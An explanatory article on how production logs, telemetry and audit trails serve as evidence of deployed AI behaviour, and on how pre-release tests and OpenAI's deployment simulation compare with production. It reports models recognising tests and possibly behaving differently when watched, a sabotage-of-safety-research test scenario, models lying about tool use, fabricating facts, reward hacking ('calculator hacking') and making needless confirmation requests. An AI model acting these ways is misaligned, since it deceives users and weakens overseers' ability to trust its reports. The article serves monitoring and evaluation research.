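# Logs, telemetry and audit trails as evidence of how deployed AI models behave

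## What is recorded when an AI model is in use

Logs, telemetry and audit trails record what happens when people use an AI model for real work. They include the text of conversations, the commands the model sends to other software, alerts from safety filters, error counts, costs, and sometimes evidence of how the work turned out. Software companies monitored their products in this way long before modern AI. Researchers, regulators and courts now also use these records as evidence of how a model behaves outside tests.

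Deployment, or production, is the period in which a model serves real users. The developer is the organisation that builds and supplies the model, and the deployer is the one that uses it in its own work or service. One company can be both, as when a developer runs its own chatbot, but a bank or shop more often rents a model from another company. Many deployed models are agents, meaning they act through tools over many steps rather than only answering. A tool is any software the model can use, such as a search engine, a database or a payment system.

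Telemetry is the data that a running system automatically sends out about its own operation. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for this data, describes several kinds in *Signals*, including logs, which record events; traces, which follow one request through an application; and metrics, which are measurements taken while the system runs. Anthropic offers all three for its programming agent, Claude Code. The metrics are running totals of sessions, costs and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The log has a separate entry for each user prompt, request to the model and tool result. The trace links these steps and records how long they take.

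An audit trail has to meet a higher standard than a log. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms defines an *audit log* simply as a chronological record of system activities. Its definition of an *audit trail* adds that the record must be "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination of the sequence of events". Someone who was not there must be able to use it to establish who or what did what, when, and under whose authority.

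### One request, field by field

In an invented example, an online furniture shop rents a model from a developer and runs it as a customer-service agent. An employee types that a customer's lamp arrived broken and asks the agent to sort it out. The agent looks up the order and proposes a refund of 84 euros. The shop wants a person to approve anything above 50 euros, so the agent waits until a supervisor clicks "yes". The payment system accepts the instruction, and the agent reports that the refund is on its way. Nine days later the customer writes to ask where her replacement lamp is.

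| Field | Entry in the invented record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 10:42:07, with a new stamp for each later step | Deployer; developer for requests that reach its servers |
| Model version | The shop asked for "model-5"; the February build of model-5 answered | Developer; deployer, from the response |
| System instructions | "You handle returns. Ask for approval above 50 euros." | Deployer, who wrote them; developer |
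| User message | "Lamp in order 5518 arrived broken. Please sort it out." | User, deployer, developer |
| Tool call | Issue refund, order 5518, 84 euros | Deployer, developer |
| Human approval | Supervisor accepted at 10:44 | Deployer |
| Tool result | "Accepted" | Deployer; developer, once the agent passes it back to the model |
| Safety score | 0.02, label "allow" | Whoever runs the safety check |
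| Outcome | Customer asks for a replacement, 12 March | Customer; deployer, in another system |

A task's trajectory is the whole record of it, from the instructions to the last result. Existing formats cover most of these rows, though unevenly. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of standard field names, has one field for the model the deployer requested and another for the model that responded, because a request for "gpt-4" can be answered by a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". Anyone who wants to know whether behaviour changed between March and June needs the dated version. The field for the model's supplier is weaker evidence. The recording software fills it in from the information available, and the entry may be wrong because many hosting companies accept requests in OpenAI's format but run another supplier's model.

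System instructions are the deployer's standing orders to the model. If an agent refunds 84 euros without asking, a reviewer can tell only from these instructions whether it broke a rule or followed one. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes recording them optional, so a deployer who accepts the defaults may have a record of what the agent did but not of the instructions it was given.

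Logs often omit the text of the conversation too. By default, Claude Code's exported log records the length of prompts and responses but not their text. If a deployer turns the text on, the entries for the model's responses include only what the model wrote to the user, not its reasoning. Even with the default settings, every event that follows from a prompt carries the same identifier, so an investigator can use it to find the records of the prompt, the requests to the model and the tool results that belong together.

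OpenTelemetry's list has no field for human approval, but Claude Code's log records each decision and its source. The source field has six possible values, which distinguish, for example, a person's one-time approval, permanent approval or refusal from a decision made automatically by a rule. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a similar record for Cowork, the company's agent for office work.

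OpenTelemetry provides a number, a label and an explanation for safety scores. The label is needed because a score of 1 can mean "relevant" under one scoring system and "not relevant" under another. Cowork's log has a verdict instead of a number. When an action that the agent proposes is subject to an automatic check, Anthropic records whether the check allowed it, blocked it, gave no usable verdict or could not run. Cowork refuses the action in the last three cases.

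The outcome is the hardest item to record. A tool result can show that the payment system accepted the instruction, but not what the customer wanted. Her letter arrives nine days later in an inbox that is not linked to the agent's log.

### Who holds which part

When a developer runs the model on its own servers, each request it receives contains the system instructions and the conversation so far, including earlier tool results, because the model needs them to continue. The supervisor's click and the customer's letter stay with the shop. How much of the text it receives the developer keeps depends on its contracts and the law.

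The developer and the deployer may hold different records of the same work, because some data never reaches the developer. Claude Code can label its events with the name of the code repository in which a programmer is working, and those labels go only to the deployer's collector, the server on which an organisation gathers its telemetry. Cowork exports nothing until an administrator supplies the collector's address, and by default it then sends its events there from the user's device. Customers on the Enterprise plan can separately ask Anthropic for transcripts of sessions.

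If the shop rents the model through a cloud host such as Amazon, its requests go to a third party, the host. When Cowork runs on such a service, its events contain no Anthropic account details because the user has no Anthropic account, so the deployer has to identify people through its own sign-in system. The user knows things that nobody logs, such as what she meant by the question and what she did with the answer. When employees ask a chatbot work questions through a personal account, their employer has no record of the exchange.

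The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, and anyone may download them and run the model. If the furniture shop had run such a model on its own machines, its requests would have stayed there, so the developer would have no record of the refund and might not know that the shop used its model. If the shop had used a hosting company's machines instead, that company could hold records, but the developer still would not. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* that one participant in a NIST workshop called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A study of a developer's own logs therefore leaves out everything that people do with downloaded copies.

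The holders could combine their records, but activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and promises of privacy to business customers can also prevent sharing. In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop call for governments to collect data that connects how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and effects follow. In the refund case, that would mean linking the agent's log to the customer's letter, which even the shop doesn't routinely do.

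### What NIST found about monitoring practice

NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues published in March 2026, is the broadest official US survey of this field so far. It sorts monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The right-hand column applies them to the furniture shop.

| Category | Guiding question | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of refunds for the right amount, month by month |
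| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times and failed requests |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Whether supervisors read a proposal before they approve it |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Messages that try to trick the agent into paying |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Refunds above the shop's limit without approval |
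| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effects on customers and on jobs, barely visible in a log |

Rao and colleagues drew on three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 federal officials, one had 26 invited specialists from universities, civil society and industry, and the largest had 157 people who took part through NIST's AI Consortium. About 200 participants came from outside government. The team also read 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the statements from the workshops by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes.

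The study's main finding is that nearly everyone agrees monitoring is needed, but validated methods, best practices and even a common vocabulary are still at an early stage. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and how. They lacked trustworthy correct answers to check a model's output against, and they struggled to assemble logs from systems spread over many machines. Human factors made up a larger share of the discussion in the workshops than in the literature, which may mean researchers have neglected how people and systems affect each other.

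A survey of this kind collects what practitioners believe and does not test whether any monitoring method works. A later review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), looked at how such methods had been evaluated. It covered 94 sources, 37 of them academic and 57 from blogs, company documents and similar material. Of the 78 that presented an approach or a tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated it in live production. For generative AI, much of the evidence consists of vendors' own claims. NIST's participants were therefore probably right about the state of the methods, and a deployer who buys a monitoring product today is in most cases relying on the seller's claim that it works.

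### Five questions to put to any record

Without settled methods, a reader of logs has to ask each time whether the record is complete and unaltered, and whether each action can be attributed to a particular person or system. The reader also has to ask whether the records represent the use in question, and whether he or she is interpreting the entries correctly.

Gaps in a record are rarely random, and they often affect the events an investigator is looking for. Claude Code can log a tool's output, but only when the call succeeds. A failed call leaves a record of the failure but no output, and a call that someone rejected leaves a record of the decision but no result. Programmers can also turn off the export of their own sessions unless an administrator has locked the setting.

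Records can be altered without bad faith. Anthropic cuts long recorded responses at 60 kilobytes by default and shortens any tool argument longer than 512 characters, and OpenTelemetry allows recording software to let users filter or cut messages before they are stored. In Claude Code, the approval step can rewrite a command, so that the command that runs differs from the one the model proposed. Someone could also deliberately tamper with a log after the event, and logging alone does not protect against this.

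Logs are most likely to fail to identify who requested an action when people share an account. Claude can work in a company's chat channels under one account for the whole organisation, and Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields there to find out who asked. Standing permissions also make it harder to tell who was responsible. When a programmer clicks "don't ask again", Claude Code's log records the programmer as the source of that one decision, but if the same rule approves later actions in an interactive session, the log lists the configuration as their source. If the furniture shop's supervisor had given such a permission in January, the log would show no human decision for the March refund.

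Accurate records can still be a poor sample of how a model is used. Companies that turn on text capture in Cowork receive text from most sessions started in the desktop application but none from web or phone sessions, so an analyst who reads the conversations sees only desktop use. Feedback forms are also a poor sample because, as one participant told Rao and colleagues, people tend to ignore them unless they are unhappy. A single trajectory does not show the prevalence of a behaviour, which is the share of conversations or tasks in which it occurs.

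Even good data can be misinterpreted, because labels do not always mean what they seem to mean. Until Anthropic changed the software, Claude Code logged certain technical failures of the approval prompt as "user_reject", so anyone counting those entries would have overstated how often people turned the agent down. Model refusals can also be miscounted, because one turn can produce two refusal entries, the first of which the user never saw because a second model had already taken over the request. In the furniture shop, the payment tool's "accepted" entry was accurate, but the customer had wanted a lamp, so the entry does not prove that the agent solved her problem.

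## Why tests before release leave behaviour in use uncertain

Rao and colleagues consider tests before release valuable but limited, because a controlled setting leaves out much of what happens in real use. A developer might still prefer such tests to logs, which people easily misread, but the tests have several separate weaknesses, and fixing one leaves the others in place.

### Few situations, and not typical ones

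A test suite contains only the situations its designers thought of. In the furniture shop, a tester might check that the agent asks for approval of an 84-euro refund but never try a customer who requests two refunds of 42 euros for the same lamp. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI warn in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that test suites may be too narrow to cover all the uses in which a new model could misbehave.

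Testers also choose prompts to find failures. They write some by hand, generate others automatically, and reuse real prompts on which earlier models went wrong. If a model gives a forbidden answer to 4% of these prompts, that figure measures how it handles hard cases, not how often it gives forbidden answers in ordinary use. The rate in ordinary use could easily be a hundred times lower, since most people ask for things like recipes or help with a spreadsheet.

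The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, because a language model normally picks each token at random from a weighted list of candidates. Rao and colleagues note that the differences can be subtle or vast. If a prompt leads to a harmful answer once in 200 runs on average, a tester who tries it once has a 99.5% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who tries it 100 times still has a 61% chance.

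### What 10,000 clean tests rule out

Simple arithmetic shows how much a clean set of tests can prove. Let *p* be the chance that a conversation contains a given failure, and *n* the number of independent tests. The chance that all *n* tests come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were large, an unbroken run of clean results would be very unlikely, so a tester can rule out every value of *p* that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains is the 95% upper bound, and it satisfies

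(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. The table applies this bound to a service with 10 million conversations a day.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
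| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. A developer can accept a high limit for minor faults, but less easily for grave ones. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it, yet it would happen every day, on average, in the service in the table.

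This ceiling on the failure rate assumes that the tests are independent random draws from real use and that the tester notices every failure. A tester may learn little more from ten thousand rewordings of 50 scenarios than from the 50 scenarios themselves. If the AI model that grades the results misses half of the failures, the ceiling doubles. The ceiling is too high if the tests are harsher than real use, and too low if they omit a whole kind of use. Extra tests do not help if the model being tested behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, because they measure only its behaviour under test.

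### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change its behaviour. Researchers measure it by asking the model directly, looking for remarks about tests in its reasoning and answers, or examining the numerical activity inside it.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether a user or an evaluator was likely to receive the output. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family.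 An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 across nine models, and 0.95 on agent tasks, though with different transcripts and questions.

Such a score may partly reflect which model wrote the transcript. Li and colleagues found that every model they checked judged transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the judgements, when it should have accounted for none. The real conversations in the study also came from public collections, which probably differ from any one company's traffic.

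Williams and colleagues, who had access to OpenAI's own traffic, gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work, each in a fresh session, and asked whether the transcript came from a test or from production. The model correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each of six groups of tests, and mistook 5.38% of production conversations for tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. In many of the production conversations it misclassified, users were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments.

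If format gives a test away, a more realistic test should be harder to spot. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a test environment that imitated Claude Code, with ordinary tasks drawn from their staff's logged use of the real program. When models had to pick the test from a pair of transcripts, most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models still recognised tests that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues suspect that this may be unavoidable, because companies probably do not yet give models such high-stakes work, so the task looks suspicious. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise finds that recognition depends on the plausibility of the task, not the realism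 of the scenario.

Models sometimes mention, without being asked, that they may be in a test. In the UK institute's scenarios, the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 raised this possibility in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. Williams and colleagues found explicit reasoning about being in a test in 26.8% of GPT-5.2's transcripts from tests for scheming (the pursuit of hidden aims), but in only 0.018% of production conversations. However, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate in its own tests.

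Studies report different percentages partly because their grading rules differ. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test", while Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, told their grader to choose the lower category when in doubt. Comparing percentages from different studies is therefore not a sound way to rank models.

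A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau measured how the internal activity of six open-weight models differed within 16 pairs of prompts that varied only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. They then used these differences to distinguish benchmark prompts from prompts in WildChat, a public dataset of real conversations. The AUROC exceeded 0.7 at each model's best layer but fell below chance at several others, especially in the Olmo models. The grader found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. Across prompts, the internal signal hardly correlated with written remarks about being tested, so a monitor that reads only the text could miss this recognition.

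### From recognition to conduct

A model that can recognise a test may not act on that knowledge. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unasked. They also assume that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their results alone do not establish that models adapt strategically to oversight.

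Experiments that alter a model's belief about whether it is being tested give more direct evidence, but their results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that inserting or removing reasoning about tests changed the rate of covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) adjusted models' internal representation of being in a test, and the effect on safety-related behaviour varied in size and direction between models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects in open-weight reasoning models. The belief can clearly affect behaviour in some models, but these experiments compare artificial conditions with each other and do not observe the same model with real users.

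Recognising a test can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences. There is some evidence for the first effect. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites work by the research company Goodfire and the UK institute in which newer open-weight models mentioned tests more often, which inflated their safety scores.

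According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned tests so often that the results were unreliable. That was sensible because a good score would not have shown that the model would behave well in production, although the evaluator had no proof that it would misbehave there.

### A moving target

Real users and tools respond to what the model does, and most tests reproduce little of this. A customer who dislikes the furniture shop's answer may rephrase her request, argue or give up, and each reaction changes what the model reads next. Williams and colleagues note that an agent's task can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, databases and other things outside the conversation, and that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. Testers can have a second model play the user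 and the tools, as the open-source testing program Petri does. But Souly and colleagues found that without detailed guidance, this second model could invent suspiciously convenient tools or return obviously fake results.

The deployed system also changes after testing. Sometimes the developer replaces the model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. But behaviour can change just as sharply when the model stays the same.

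On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot run by Elon Musk's company xAI on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, and Grok supplied them and then talked at length about attacks on white farmers. xAI later blamed an unauthorised change made to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Newsday (2025) reported that an employee had made it, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had circumvented its review process for prompts.

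If xAI's own explanation is correct, the same trained model behaved differently after someone edited its instructions, and no earlier test with the old instructions could have revealed the problem. A log would show which answers came after the edit if it stored the system instructions with each request and not just the model's version, which would have stayed the same.

xAI reversed the edit and promised to publish Grok's system prompts. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports, the company also promised stricter checks on changes and a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss. It had blamed an unauthorised change for a different episode only three months earlier, so the promise to monitor live answers was at least as important as the promise of better review.

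Smaller changes are common. Williams and colleagues tracked rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT over several GPT-5-series releases. For the median category, the rate varied more within a single release than between consecutive releases, but the reverse was true for the quarter of categories with the largest variation. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a new model. Anyone who wants to know how the product behaves, however, also needs to monitor the effects of those adjustments.

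### Why developers still need tests

Testers can deliberately create dangerous situations without harming anyone. Souly and colleagues, for example, cast four models as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. They varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, whether the model faced replacement, and whether it worked alone. An automated grader flagged some cases as sabotage attempts, but people who read a sample of them found only false alarms. Two of the models often refused to take part in research that they considered inappropriate.

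No model sabotaged the research in the simulation, which counts in the models' favour, but Souly and colleagues concede that a model might attempt sabotage only when it was highly confident it would not be caught. Even so, it would be reckless to wait for a real laboratory's logs to settle the matter. A single case of sabotage in the simulation would have proved that the model was capable of it, and the developer could have tried to correct the model before release.

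Williams and colleagues defend stress tests for the same reason, even though they developed a rival method that forecasts a new model's behaviour by replaying past conversations with it. A stress test can show whether a model will do something dangerous given the opportunity, while production records can show how often such opportunities arise and what the model then does, but only after any harm has happened. Old records also help little when a developer gives a model a new ability. If the furniture shop's agent gained access to customers' bank accounts, no past conversation would show how it used that access, so the shop would have to test for it.

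## Experiments that compare forecasts with production records

A developer who forecasts how often a new model will misbehave can check the forecast against production logs once the model is in use. OpenAI published such a comparison in June 2026. Williams and colleagues made the forecasts with a method they call deployment simulation. They take real conversations with an older model, have the unreleased model write the next reply in each, and count the faults in the new replies.

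### How the simulation works

The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations and keeps the preceding conversation with each one. The unreleased model then writes the next reply in a setting that imitates the live product. Suppose someone planned a trip with GPT-5.2 over four messages and then asked for the total cost. GPT-5.4, the unreleased model, would read the whole exchange, including GPT-5.2's replies, and write its own answer to the last question.

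An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The developer adds any important ones to the list, then writes and freezes instructions for a grader (an AI model that labels replies) for each category. The forecast for each category is the share of simulated replies that the grader flags. After release, the same grader reads the model's replies to real users, and the developer compares the two rates.

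The model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation cannot show how the user would have reacted or what the model would have done next. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments but saw no meaningful gain in accuracy.

Researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were kinds of deception, such as inventing a tool's output.

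The study's "production rate" is a rate for consumer chats without attached files, which leaves out much of what people do with OpenAI's models. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the programming agent Codex, and all traffic from the API, the interface other companies pay to use the models through. They also dropped conversations with attached files because their software could not process them. The furniture shop's refund agent would have used the API, so the study would have excluded its conversations.

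### Forecasts of direction and size

Before a release, a developer most needs to know whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test set of real prompts on which earlier models had gone wrong. Both methods covered nine categories of disallowed content across three changes of model, giving 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts in seven.

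Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not show a change, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a wrong answer. Without extremism, the simulation scores nine out of ten and the challenging prompts seven out of ten, and over all 27 comparisons the scores are 20 and 16. The simulation's lead is smaller than the headline figures suggest. The challenging prompts are also a rather weak baseline. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for GPT-5.2, warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

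The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 pairs of category and model, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a rise from 5 to 10 like a rise from 50 to 100. However, a high correlation is easy to achieve when some faults are always a hundred times more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the rates that Williams and colleagues publish give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

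OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the announcement of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

### A forecast of no change did as well

The results did not support the main hypothesis in Williams and colleagues' study, that the simulation would forecast more accurately than repeating the previous model's rates. Williams and colleagues had preregistered this hypothesis, filing it and the statistical test publicly before they looked at the outcomes. The simulation needs hundreds of thousands of new replies and repeating the old rates needs none, so the simulation ought to be more accurate to justify the extra work.

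Their test gives each forecast a penalty that grows as the observed count becomes more surprising. If the forecast rate is *p* and the grader flags *K* of *N* production replies, the penalty per reply is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

For each category, the researchers subtracted the simulation's penalty from the old rate's penalty, and they averaged the differences. The simulation had the smaller penalty in 11 of the 20 categories but did slightly worse on average. If neither forecast were better, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The researchers therefore recalculated the average for every possible combination of signs and counted the share of averages that were at least as high as the observed one. This share, the p-value, was 0.66. A value below 0.05 would conventionally count as support for the simulation.

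The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

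The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the new level almost exactly. But it lost about as much accuracy on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools, and its result on calculator hacking made its average worse still. For harassment, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) had forecast at release that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. The revised simulation lowered the forecast to 36.5, further from the 63.4 that the grader later found.

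Williams and colleagues disclosed that revision. They filed their first forecasts in March 2026, improved the software, and filed new ones on 20 April. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but they say that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. Afterwards they found two mistakes. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates look like a worse forecast than they were. Correcting it raised the p-value for the main hypothesis from 0.20 to 0.66. An error in the rates derived from the challenging prompts had also made the simulation look better than it was, and correcting that raised the p-value for that comparison from 0.006 to 0.047. They do not treat the second result as confirmed, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections weakened the evidence for their own method, which is a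 good reason to trust their account.

Williams and colleagues defend the simulation by pointing to the 11 categories in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was more accurate than the old rates in eight of them, and large changes matter most to a decision about release. But nobody knows before release which categories will change, and in these 11 a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor. The simulation was more accurate in only three of the nine steadier categories. OpenAI's announcement compares the two methods only for the categories with large changes, and The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* leaves out the comparison with old rates. A developer could reasonably use the simulation as a warning of large shifts, but there is no evidence yet that the simulated rates are generally more accurate than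 the rates in last month's log.

### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which ChatGPT uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. If a user asks for 17% of 2,340, for example, the model might type the calculation into the browser tool and present this as research. OpenAI classes the behaviour as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted.

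Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later applied their audit to that release, they found that it would have caught the behavior in advance. The result is encouraging, but calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the result shows little about how well the audit finds rarer faults. For GPT-5.4, they concluded that no new kind of misalignment occurred at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more, assuming that the audit detects any fault that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

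For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the graders found 35.2 in production, about 21 times as many. A developer who assumed the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own production conversations. The conversations now came from the right period and the right model, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment, meaning the software, settings and tools around the model. They could then split each error into two factors:

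forecast ÷ observed = (forecast ÷ rerun) × (rerun ÷ observed).

The first factor measures the effect of starting from GPT-5.2's conversations, and the second measures the effect of the environment. The two effects can partly cancel, so a forecast may be accurate even when both are large. The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they used different software from what serves ChatGPT, and they have since corrected this.

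OpenAI regards this as good news because repairing an environment is easier than predicting what users will ask. That is a fair reading, but the repair has not yet been tested with a blind forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, called the method "still experimental" and acknowledged significant biases. By July the software had changed so much that, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), nobody could fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts against production. However, the July report gives a median environment error of only 1.2 for disallowed content, from a rerun of GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. It also forecasts changes by comparing simulations of the new and old models, so distortions that affect both equally cancel out.

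Agents make the environment much harder to imitate, because a developer cannot run an unreleased model on live systems where it might break something. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second AI model simulate the tools' responses for about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given Codex. They gave this second model the original trajectory, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to some services. When a GPT-5.4 judge compared pairs of real and simulated work, it mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a perfect imitation. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

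When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in this way, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real logs. This suggests that the simulated tools are realistic, but it does not yet show that the method can forecast a new model's behaviour, because a new model may take a different path and need tool results that nobody recorded. OpenAI nevertheless relies on the method for agents. In September 2026 it reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

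### Whether the model notices the simulation

Williams and colleagues also checked GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness on simulated conversations, using three measures.

| Share of GPT-5.2's transcripts | Production | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when the model is asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
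| Reasoning considers oversight of any kind | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The simulation is far closer to production than to most of the tests, as one would expect when the model reads messages from real people. But GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations in this comparison, whereas in a forecast the new model reads an older model's replies. Li and colleagues found that authorship sways such judgements, so the new model might notice the difference. The GPT-5.4 forecast is somewhat reassuring. GPT-5.4 mentioned being in a test at a rate of 2.7 in 100,000 when replying to GPT-5.2's conversations, compared with 2.2 in 100,000 in production. Neither figure includes suspicions that the model did not write down.

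### Forecasts without private logs

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay those in the WildChat dataset. To collect it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Users needed no account, but they had to consent to the collection and release of their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the project gathered 1.04 million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

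The offer attracted an unusual mix of users and requests. Among English conversations, 61.9% opened with a request for creative writing or similar help, and only 6.7% with one about programming. About 16% of users' IP addresses were in Russia and 10% in China. At least one of two automated filters flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring such collections, found a cluster of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Most conversations consisted of one message and one reply, and GPT-3.5 supplied the answers in 76% of all conversations.

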